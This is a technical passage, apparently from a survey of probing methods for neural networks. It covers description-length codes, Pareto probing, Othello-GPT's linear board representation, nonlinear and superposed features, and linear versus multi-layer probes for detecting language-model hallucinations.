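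L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i+1 | activations of block i+1)

Here θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and i runs from 1 to S − 1. The following example has 800 words and four tags, and its numbers are invented.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real task: bits per label | Real task: cost | Control task: bits per label | Control task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
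| 1–100 | nothing | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.8 | 80 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.4 | 80 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.2 | 80 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Total | | | 440 | | 980 |

Suppose that a probe trained on all 800 labels ends up equally good at both tasks, at 0.1 bits per label, or 80 bits in total. Its final performance wouldn't distinguish the tasks, even though the control labels took more than twice as many bits to send. Voita and Titov treat the remaining bits, 900 for the control task and 360 for the other, as the number needed to describe the model. This split is only approximate. Finzi and colleagues, who use an online code to estimate how much structure a model has learned, point out that the code doesn't easily separate the bits that describe the model from those that describe the data, and they call their estimate crude.

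### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the 2019 part-of-speech data and its control task, in which each word has the same random tag wherever it appears. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
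| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random control tags than on the real tags, yet the control tags need a much longer code. A context-free vector determines the control tag but not always the real one, so the control tags are more predictable from these vectors, even though they are harder to learn. Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong here and code length is correct, but the accuracy reflects this real difference in predictability.

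The variational probe for the real tags at layer 0 was smaller than the one for the control tags. After training, it kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags. Counting only the inputs that survived, the probes had roughly 17,000 and 127,000 weights, respectively. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept about 40,000 weights, slightly fewer than a full linear probe has.

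Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task for every probe except the two with 50 units, but both codes were shorter for the real task in all ten settings. They conclude that researchers don't need to search for the right settings. The real-task results support this, since the online code at layer 1 stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. The control task's code varied much more at the same layer, from 477 to 790 kilobits. All ten probes had at least one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a hidden layer to a linear probe shortens the code. With 1,000 units per layer, adding a second hidden layer lengthened the real task's online code at layer 1 from 88 to 96 kilobits.

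Code length also gave a more stable ranking of ELMo's layers. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%), but its code was clearly shorter with all five seeds tried. However, the code for the control task is also shorter at layer 1. A layer that makes words easier to identify therefore gets a shorter code, just as it gets higher accuracy. In conditional probing, easier word identification explained most of layer 1's lead.

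The two codes usually agree. On seven tasks, Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. For part of speech at layer 1, accuracy was only slightly lower for the random copy (95.7% against 97.8%), but its online code was 53% longer. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code at layer 2 was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8). The codes also disagreed about which trained layer was better for named entities and for classifying relations.

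Memorizing a vocabulary adds many bits to a probe's description length, but learning a simple computation adds few. Two hidden units can compute the XOR of two clean features, so a probe that does this itself may add few bits to the code. If learning XOR took 300 bits, a multi-layer probe would have a shorter code than a linear one after roughly 300 labels, because the linear probe needs a full bit for each label. A short code therefore shows that the property is easy to learn from the activations, but not whether the network had already computed it.

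### Learning curves

The online code can be read from a probe's learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot loss on new data and show how several measures correspond to features of the same curve. The usual probe score is the curve's height at one dataset size, and mutual information depends on its height with unlimited data. The online code is the area under the curve up to n examples.

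If the curves of two representations cross, which one looks better can depend on n. Whitney and colleagues give an example in which the label is the XOR of many input bits. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which allows good but imperfect predictions after only a few examples. The other is the raw input, from which a suitable learner can work out the rule exactly, but only after about as many examples as there are bits. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter code only when the dataset is small.

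They found the same kind of reversal on the ELMo part-of-speech task. (Their code lengths are in nats, units of about 1.44 bits.)

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code length, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Code length, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | more than 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, the context-free vectors of layer 0 look best, perhaps because the tags of common words are quick to learn from them. With the larger dataset they look worst. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε in advance. One can then count the examples a probe needs to reach it, as in the last row, or add up the loss above ε along the way:

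surplus description length = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

With 461 examples, both measures return only a lower bound, so the researcher can see that there isn't enough data. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose ε. When curves cross, the choice of representation can depend on how strict the target is.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing a target loss. They take the final model's loss on new data, multiply it by the number of training examples, and subtract the result from the code length. They developed this measure for fine-tuning whole language models, but the arithmetic is the same for a probe. It would help with ELMo's layer 0, where part of the code length comes from ambiguity that no amount of training can remove. The measure is zero on average if labels are random for every example, but it would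 be large for a probe that learned a control task's tags.

### Comparing whole frontiers

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that description length depends on the prior, and that a researcher can choose a prior under which almost any kind of probe scores well. They recommend measuring accuracy and complexity separately. A researcher trains many probes, plots the accuracy of each against its complexity, and keeps those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, up to some maximum complexity, is called the hypervolume and serves as a summary score.

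Pimentel and colleagues use four measures of complexity:

- The rank of a linear probe's weight matrix.
- The nuclear norm of that matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. It is a smoother relative of rank that also grows with the size of the weights.
- The accuracy the same kind of probe reaches on its own training data after the labels have been shuffled.
- The same accuracy when the words are shuffled as well, so that the probe can't exploit sentence structure.

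The last two resemble a control task, but they shuffle labels across individual tokens and score the probe on its training examples, so they measure only how many arbitrary labels the probe can fit.

Judging representations only by how well the simplest probes do also leads to odd results. When probes predicted part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either fastText or a "one-hot" representation, which gives each word type its own vector, beat BERT at every value of the nuclear norm. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, and one-hot vectors provide that directly. The comparison may also be unfair to BERT. Training adjusted the one-hot vectors along with the probe, which effectively gave the probe a lookup table, but the nuclear norm covers only the probe's weight matrix and so didn't count that table. Under the shuffled-label measure, which does account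 for such a table, one-hot vectors had a lower hypervolume than BERT in all five languages tested.

Simple probes were about as accurate as complex ones on part of speech and on dependency labels. Even giving each word its most common tag scored 86% on English part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that these tasks are too easy to show what context adds, and turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find every word's parent in the sentence. The table gives hypervolumes under the shuffled-label measure.

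| Language | Part of speech: fastText | Part of speech: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT's advantage over fastText is much larger on parsing, except in Marathi, which has very little training data. Linear probes also fell behind multi-layer ones on this task. But fastText is a weak baseline here because its vectors contain no information about neighboring words. In Voita and Titov's experiments, adding untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors raised accuracy on dependency labels from 80.9% to 90.3%, compared with 94.0% for the trained network. Some of BERT's lead in parsing may likewise come from combining information across words, rather than from what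 BERT learned in training, but the comparison didn't include an untrained network to check this.

### Uses on language models since 2025

The online code has no explicit prior, but it depends on the training procedure, the order of the examples and the block schedule. Voita and Titov's blocks roughly double in size, starting from 0.1% of the data. If the sender in the invented example used the uniform code for the first 200 labels instead of 100, the totals would rise from 440 and 980 bits to 560 and 1,000, and the gap between the tasks would shrink. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, instead updates one probe after every batch and mixes in older examples, so its code lengths are not comparable with those from Voita and Titov's schedule. Li (2026) argues more generally, in *A Controlled Counterexample to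 Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, that such a score mixes the information in a representation with the complexity and biases of the probe.

Comparisons within one study avoid much of this problem. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used the variational code with linear probes on 50 training runs of small language models, covering five sizes with ten random seeds each. They divided each code length by the code length for the same model before training. On seven language tasks, this ratio began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and leveled off around step 10,000 of 143,000. The probes' ordinary scores followed nearly the same course, so code length added little information about when the models learned. It did add information about the effect of model size. Larger models scored higher on tasks about both syntax and meaning, but their code-length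 ratios were clearly better only on tasks about meaning, such as sentiment.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the online code to measure how easily a probe can learn a person's gender from BERT-type models' activations for a short biography. Gender was easiest to extract at the last layer. Shortly before that layer, it was harder to extract than from the same network with random weights, so training had apparently made it less accessible there. Some of the bias-reduction methods they tested made the models' outputs less biased but made gender easier to extract from the activations.

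## Properties that linear probes miss

Control tasks and description lengths guard against crediting a network with something the probe learned by itself, but linear probes can lead to the opposite error. A network may encode a property in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover, and a researcher who sees the probe fail may conclude that the property isn't there. In the best-known case, the network did store the information along directions that a linear probe could read, but the researchers' labels didn't match those directions.

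### The Othello model

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model trained only to continue a sequence would learn anything about the process that produced it. They used Othello, a game in which black and white take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move turns over the opposing discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so a single move can change the color of discs far from the new one.

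Othello-GPT is a small language model with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token naming a square, and the training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorized games.

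They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong.

| Network | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Trained | Multi-layer | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Untrained | Linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| Untrained | Multi-layer | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |

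The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the multi-layer probes did far better. Because the multi-layer probes gained so little from the untrained network, they can't have been working out the whole board from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly, and supported this by editing the activations and observing how the predicted moves changed.

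The linear probes' error rate suggests that they learned where the discs were but almost nothing about their color. About 53% of the squares were empty. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colors at random would get half of the remaining 47% wrong, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes did barely better than that.

### Mine and yours

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found the result suspicious. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he explains that either the model used a nonlinear code, or it stored simpler features linearly and the multi-layer probe computed the disc colors from them. He noticed that some individual neurons were active on every other move. One seemed to detect white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and the opposite colors on even moves. The model has to predict moves for both players, and it was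 tracking whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" and trained linear probes on the same network. At the best layer, these probes were 99.6% accurate. Linear probes for black and white reached only 75.0%, and multi-layer ones 98.7%. Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear representation of the opposing player's pieces. (The 2023 paper's untrained baseline is hard to use, because its accuracy of 34% to 37% is well below the 61.8% that comes from always picking a square's most common state at that point in the game.)

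The relabeling works because color is an XOR. Let u be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The color of a disc, with black as +1, is then

color = u × p

A linear probe can add u (whether a piece is "mine" or "yours") and p (which player is to move), but it cannot multiply them to get the piece's color. Neither one alone predicts the color, because "mine" switches between black and white with every move. Nanda guessed that the multi-layer probe had learned to do the multiplication itself. As evidence, he trained a linear probe only on one player's moves. It was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once he reversed its output.

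The linear probes for black and white correctly showed that no weighted sum of the activations distinguishes the two colors well, even though Marks found that linear probes could read XORs of much stranger pairs of features in Llama. The mistake was to infer that the model had no linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" and illustrate it with an imagined physics model that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, depending on which quantity the researcher considers natural.

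With relabeling, the researcher computes the XOR when preparing the labels, so the probe doesn't have to. This is an improvement because the researcher knows exactly what the new labels add, whereas what a multi-layer probe computes is hidden in its weights.

The multi-layer probe was still essential to the discovery. With linear probes alone, a researcher would have seen errors of about 20% on the trained network and 27% on the untrained one, and might well have dropped the subject. The multi-layer result showed that there was something to find, but it was misleading about the form of the representation. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, expected a truly nonlinear one.

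### Features that need two dimensions

Nanda's suspicion came from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the features present. The weak version of the hypothesis applies to some features and the strong version to all of them. In many statements of the hypothesis, each feature also has a single direction, so one number is enough to express the feature.

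In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) challenged this last part. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and grouped directions that were close together. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did in another. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle are not, because knowing one narrows the other to at most two values.

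Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. On 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. Moving the activation to another point on the circle shifted their answers toward the corresponding day.

A linear probe can read the day from such a circle without difficulty. Place day j at the angle θⱼ = 2πj/7, so that its coordinates are x = cos θⱼ and y = sin θⱼ. Give the probe the following score for each day i:

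scoreᵢ = x cos θᵢ + y sin θᵢ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Each day's score is a weighted sum of x and y. It equals 1 for the correct day, 0.62 for the days next to it, −0.22 for those two days away and −0.90 for those three days away. The correct day always scores highest, and scaling up the weights brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. A yes-or-no probe for Tuesday also works, by checking whether Tuesday's score is above 0.8. Engels and colleagues found the circle's coordinates with a linear probe that had two outputs, one for the cosine and one for the sine. They call the feature nonlinear only in the sense that one dimension is not enough to represent it.

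Some questions about the day are out of reach, though. A straight line can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest, so a linear probe can read "weekend" from the circle, but it can't read "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". Cover's formula gives the same answer. For seven points and three weights, it allows 44 of the 128 possible labelings, which are exactly the runs of consecutive days, counting none and all. A probe that must predict the day's number from 1 to 7 with a single weighted sum also does badly, since days 7 and 1 are neighbors on the circle. (A real activation has many other dimensions, which may make these properties readable.)

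Nor can a linear probe do the arithmetic. Suppose an activation holds the starting day as an angle α and the number of days to add as an angle β, each on its own circle. The answer is at α + β, and

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The products put the answer beyond a linear probe until the model has computed it. A multi-layer probe could learn to compute it first.

### A code based on magnitude

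In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case that this kind of relabeling would not fix. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and carry everything forward in a single vector. The smallest networks stored a symbol along the same direction wherever it occurred in the sequence, and marked its position by the size of the multiple of that direction they added to the vector. The multiple was smaller for each later position.

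Take just two symbols, A = +1 and B = −1, and a one-number memory in which each symbol counts 0.4 times as much as the previous one. For three symbols, the memory holds s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.16s₃:

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

All eight numbers are different, so each one determines all three symbols. The sign gives the first symbol. The second symbol changes three times along the line and the third changes seven times, but a linear probe has only one threshold, so it gets at most 75% of the cases right for the second symbol and 62.5% for the third.

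The network reads the memory in order, one symbol at a time. It outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, receives it back as input, removes it from the memory and continues with what is left. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. They built a probe that works the same way and tested it against ordinary probes that had to predict the whole sequence at once. The table shows the percentage of sequences recovered.

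| Size of the network's memory | Linear | Multi-layer | Peeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2 | 92 |
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 97 |
| 128 | 31 | 55 | 100 |
| 256 | 89 | 98 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

At size 64, the multi-layer probe failed almost as badly as the linear one, and the one-number example suggests why. In that example, the ninth symbol would change 511 times along the line. Each hidden unit adds only one bend to a probe's output, so a probe with one hidden layer would need about 500 units, while peeling takes nine steps.

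The low scores come from the code, not the size of the network. The researchers also trained networks of size 64 that did not receive their own outputs back and so could not peel. A linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from these networks. The researchers discovered the code when they looked inside the network and saw that the gates that admit new input closed gradually over the sequence. To check this further, they replaced one symbol in the memory at the magnitude for its position, and the network of size 64 then produced the intended sequence 87% of the time.

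Some larger networks stored pairs of neighboring symbols linearly, so the problem was again the choice of labels. At size 256, exchanging the parts of the memory assigned to single symbols worked only 18% of the time, but exchanging the parts assigned to pairs worked 97% of the time.

The onion code is a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about language models. The task was artificial, the code suits only information that a network reads back in a fixed order, and large enough networks did not rely on it. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in language models, which must fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions, but they did not test this.

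### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

That crowding can defeat a linear probe even if the strong hypothesis is true. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the hypothesis combines two claims that researchers have often treated as equivalent. The first is that a network stores features linearly:

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

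Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. The second claim is that a linear probe can recover each feature, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation's entries is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

A linear probe can fail to recover a feature even when the network stores that feature as a direction. Suppose a network's activations have two numbers, and feature A adds (1, 0), feature B adds (0, 1) and feature C adds (0.6, 0.6), with at most two features on at a time. The seven possible activations are all different, so a lookup table can recover every feature. But C alone gives (0.6, 0.6), which lies inside the square whose corners are the activations for "nothing", "A", "B" and "A and B". Any straight line that puts C's point on the positive side also puts at least one corner there, so a linear probe for C must make a mistake.

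In general, when a probe looks for one feature, every other active feature may add a little to its score or subtract a little from it. If k features are active at once and all the errors point the same way, each must stay below about ε/k. That requires directions that are very nearly perpendicular, which takes many dimensions. Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions d a network needs to hold m features when at most k are active:

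- With nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements.
- With linear decoding, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and the network needs at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k).

The main difference between the two bounds is k versus k². Both still let the number of features grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so features can be linearly readable even when there are far more of them than dimensions.

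The table compares the linear and nonlinear cases for a million features that are either on or off, with ε = 0.5, which is enough to tell on from off. The proof of the linear upper bound uses random directions and shows that a size of 4k² ln m/ε² is sufficient. The theorem for the nonlinear case doesn't specify the constant, so the table shows only k ln(m/k) and only the rows' growth rates are comparable.

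| Decoding | 10 active | 20 active | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, every combination of features | 22,105 | 88,419 | 4.0 times |
| Nonlinear, up to a constant | 115 | 216 | 1.9 times |

Doubling the number of active features quadruples the activation size that guarantees linear decoding but less than doubles the size needed for nonlinear decoding. By the linear formula, an activation of 4,096 numbers is guaranteed to be large enough for at most four active features.

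A multi-layer probe may not achieve the nonlinear bound. The classical method behind that bound searches all the combinations of features that would produce the activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a single ReLU to a linear probe makes no real difference, because a function that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two activations' scores. They leave decoders with two layers as an open question.

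The quadratic figure is also a guarantee for the worst case, in which one set of probes has to work for every possible combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, published in September, asks for less. If the directions are random and someone fixes the set of active features without looking at them, the errors usually have different signs and partly cancel. Without noise, the probes then recover all m features with a failure probability of at most δ if

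d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

With the same million features and a failure probability of 1%, this comes to 1,529 dimensions for 10 active features and 3,058 for 20. A 4,096-dimensional activation would be enough for 26 active features instead of four.

This is closer to what researchers measure, since a probe's accuracy is an average over typical inputs. But the result assumes that feature directions are random and independent of which features occur together, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. In a real model, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, so a linear probe may work well on ordinary text and fail on unusual combinations of features, such as a text about Christmas in July.

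### What a failed linear probe shows

When a linear probe fails, training has found no weighted sum of these activations that predicts these labels. The cause may be too little data or too strong a penalty on the weights. If the probe still fails with plenty of data, it is reasonable to conclude that no single neuron reading those activations could pick out the property, though a whole layer of neurons still could. A single neuron has the same limit as the probe because it also starts from a weighted sum.

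A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, or that the network stores it nonlinearly. Othello-GPT stored the ownership of each disc along a direction, and feature C in the two-number example also has a direction. Even when both linear and multi-layer probes fail, the information may still be present, as it was in the small recurrent networks.

If a multi-layer probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the information is present, but it is still unclear why the linear probe failed. For example, hidden layers improve probes for dependency edges in ELMo, but the reason is unknown. Nanda's test can help when a researcher suspects that another variable reverses how the model encodes a property, as the player's turn does in Othello. The researcher splits the data by that variable and trains a linear probe on each part. If both probes succeed, and one works on the other's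 data with its output reversed, the original linear probe failed because of how the data was labeled.

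## Whether a multi-layer probe's higher score is a real gain

A multi-layer probe can also beat a linear one because the researcher fitted the linear one badly. Two studies differ on whether hidden layers help to detect hallucinations, the fluent but false answers that language models sometimes give. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a carefully fitted linear probe does as well as one with a hidden layer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that probes with hidden layers outperform even well-fitted linear ones. Both studies report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

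### Three ways to fit a linear probe

Every linear probe computes a weighted sum, but there are several ways to choose the weights w. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together within a class. Three common choices are:

- Difference of means: w = δ
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA): w = Σ⁻¹δ
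- Regularized logistic regression: the w that minimizes ½‖w‖² + C × (total log loss on the training labels)

In logistic regression, a smaller C means a stronger penalty on large weights.

LDA improves on the difference of means by canceling noise. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and the class averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate. But if the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 within a class, the second one predicts much of the noise in the first. LDA subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.19.

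Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the resulting scores for classes that follow normal distributions with the same covariance:

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, the difference of means scores 0.76 and LDA scores 0.95. Under these assumptions no classifier, linear or not, can beat LDA, so a hidden layer could add nothing. A researcher who used the difference of means as the linear baseline would still see a multi-layer probe score almost 0.2 higher.

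### Why covariance estimates go wrong

LDA requires the true covariance matrix, but a researcher has only an estimate. For activations of 3,072 numbers, the size in Llama-3.2-3B, the matrix has 4,720,128 distinct entries to estimate. LDA also inverts the matrix, which magnifies some of the estimation errors.

Bhandari and colleagues illustrate the problem using noise that is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, so the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix (the variances along its principal directions) are all 1. With n examples in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix spread out between roughly (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². For 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, this range is 0.37 to 1.94. LDA inverts the estimate, so it gives some directions five times as much weight as others when it should weight them all equally. With 1.22 million examples, the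 range narrows to 0.90 to 1.10. With fewer examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues of the estimate are zero, so it has no inverse.

Shrinkage reduces the error by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix. If the researcher first scales every coordinate to a variance of 1, the simpler matrix can be the identity:

shrunk estimate = (1 − α) × estimate + α × identity

With α = 0.5, the range of 0.37 to 1.94 becomes 0.69 to 1.47. With α = 1, the probe ignores correlations, so it would lose the benefit of the second coordinate in the two-coordinate example. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates α from the data and shrinks strongly only when sampling noise is large compared with the structure that shrinkage would remove.

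The class averages are uncertain too. Hai and Li generated 300 random examples in 768 dimensions with no real difference between the classes, yet the direct estimate of their separation was 3.24 standard deviations. A real separation that large would give the best probe an AUROC of 0.99. Nearly all of the estimated separation came from noise in the averages. With 150 examples per class and uncorrelated noise, two sample averages typically differ by √(768 × 2/150), or 3.2, by chance. Estimating the difference separately on two halves of the data, so that the errors don't reinforce each other, reduced the figure to 0.50 standard deviations.

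Logistic regression avoids estimating a covariance matrix, but it also overfits without a penalty. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports fitting unpenalized logistic probes for 148 concepts, with far more dimensions than examples. All 148 probes classified every training example correctly, as Cover's theorem would predict even for random labels. Once a probe separates the training data, enlarging its weights always lowers the loss further, and only a penalty stops the weights from growing.

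### Hallucinations in ready-made answers

Lee and colleagues tested probes on three datasets that supply both truthful and hallucinated answers. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B processed these answers but did not generate them, and the probes used the activation at the last token. In TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset, each training set had about 3,300 examples. This is fewer than the activations' 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so LDA without shrinkage was impossible there. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

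| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, C = 0.001 | 0.952 |
| Multi-layer, 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

The multi-layer probe scored within 0.002 of the regularized logistic regression in all nine cases. Shrinkage LDA closed 73% of the gap between the difference of means and regularized logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal appears complex mostly because covariance is hard to estimate.

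Their results on instruction-tuned versions of the models show how a weak baseline can mislead. With C = 1.0, the default in a popular software library, logistic regression scored 0.935 and a multi-layer probe on the same layer scored 0.950, so the hidden layer seemed to help. With C = 0.001, logistic regression scored 0.957 and the multi-layer probe's advantage disappeared. A multi-layer probe's score also depends on how researchers fit it. An earlier two-layer design scored 0.919 on the base models, 0.033 below the multi-layer probe in the table.

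The paper's title overstates how much one direction can do. The difference of means ranks 16.6% of pairs wrongly, compared with 4.8% for regularized logistic regression. Even a logistic regression on 100 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.840, slightly better than the difference of means. Lee and colleagues argue that this one direction dominates because detection fell to 0.499 when they removed it from the activations. But removing it makes the class averages equal, which leaves a linear probe with nothing to use, by the same convexity argument as for XOR. In the two-coordinate example, removing the first coordinate would also reduce a linear probe to chance, even though most of its advantage over the difference of means comes from the second. The close match between logistic regression and the multi-layer probe is much better evidence that the signal is linear.

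Lee and colleagues also compared logistic regression with twelve more complex designs, such as probes that track how activations change from layer to layer. Eleven of them have scores on the datasets they were trained on, ranging from 0.680 to 0.890, and none matched logistic regression. This is weaker evidence against hidden layers than it seems, because several of the designs first compress the activation, one of them to 12 numbers. Poor fitting may explain other low scores, such as the 0.870 for logistic regression on an early, a middle and a late layer together, since the middle layer alone gave 0.941.

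Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to ready-made answers. In a small test on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote, the difference of means from ready-made answers scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, while a probe on ready-made answers reached 0.943. They note that Liang and Wang (2025) found gains from hidden layers when detecting hallucinations token by token in free-form text, and suggest that the setting explains the different result.

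### Hallucinations in a model's own answers

Bhandari and colleagues had three small models answer 20,000 questions from TriviaQA, sampled 32 answers to each, and marked an answer correct if it roughly matched the reference. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes on the activation at that word to predict whether the word correctly labelled the answer. The multi-layer probe had three hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units.

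The table gives AUROC on new TriviaQA questions and on two other sets of questions, HaluEval and PopQA, without any retraining.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Multi-layer | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2b | LDA | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multi-layer | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LDA | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-layer | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
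| Qwen2.5-3B | LDA | 0.632 | 0.643 | 0.595 |

On TriviaQA, the multi-layer probe beats LDA by 0.05 to 0.10. Poor covariance estimates do not seem to explain the gap. Using all the training data instead of 20,000 examples raised LDA's score by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen, but most of the gap remained. Shrinkage then made almost no difference, and the Ledoit–Wolf method gave an α below 0.0001 for every model.

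That calculation assumes independent examples. Gemma's 643,188 training examples are not independent because they come from only 20,000 questions, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent examples would. Bhandari and colleagues also chose α by testing on new questions, which doesn't require independent examples. Doing so changed the test scores by at most 0.010.

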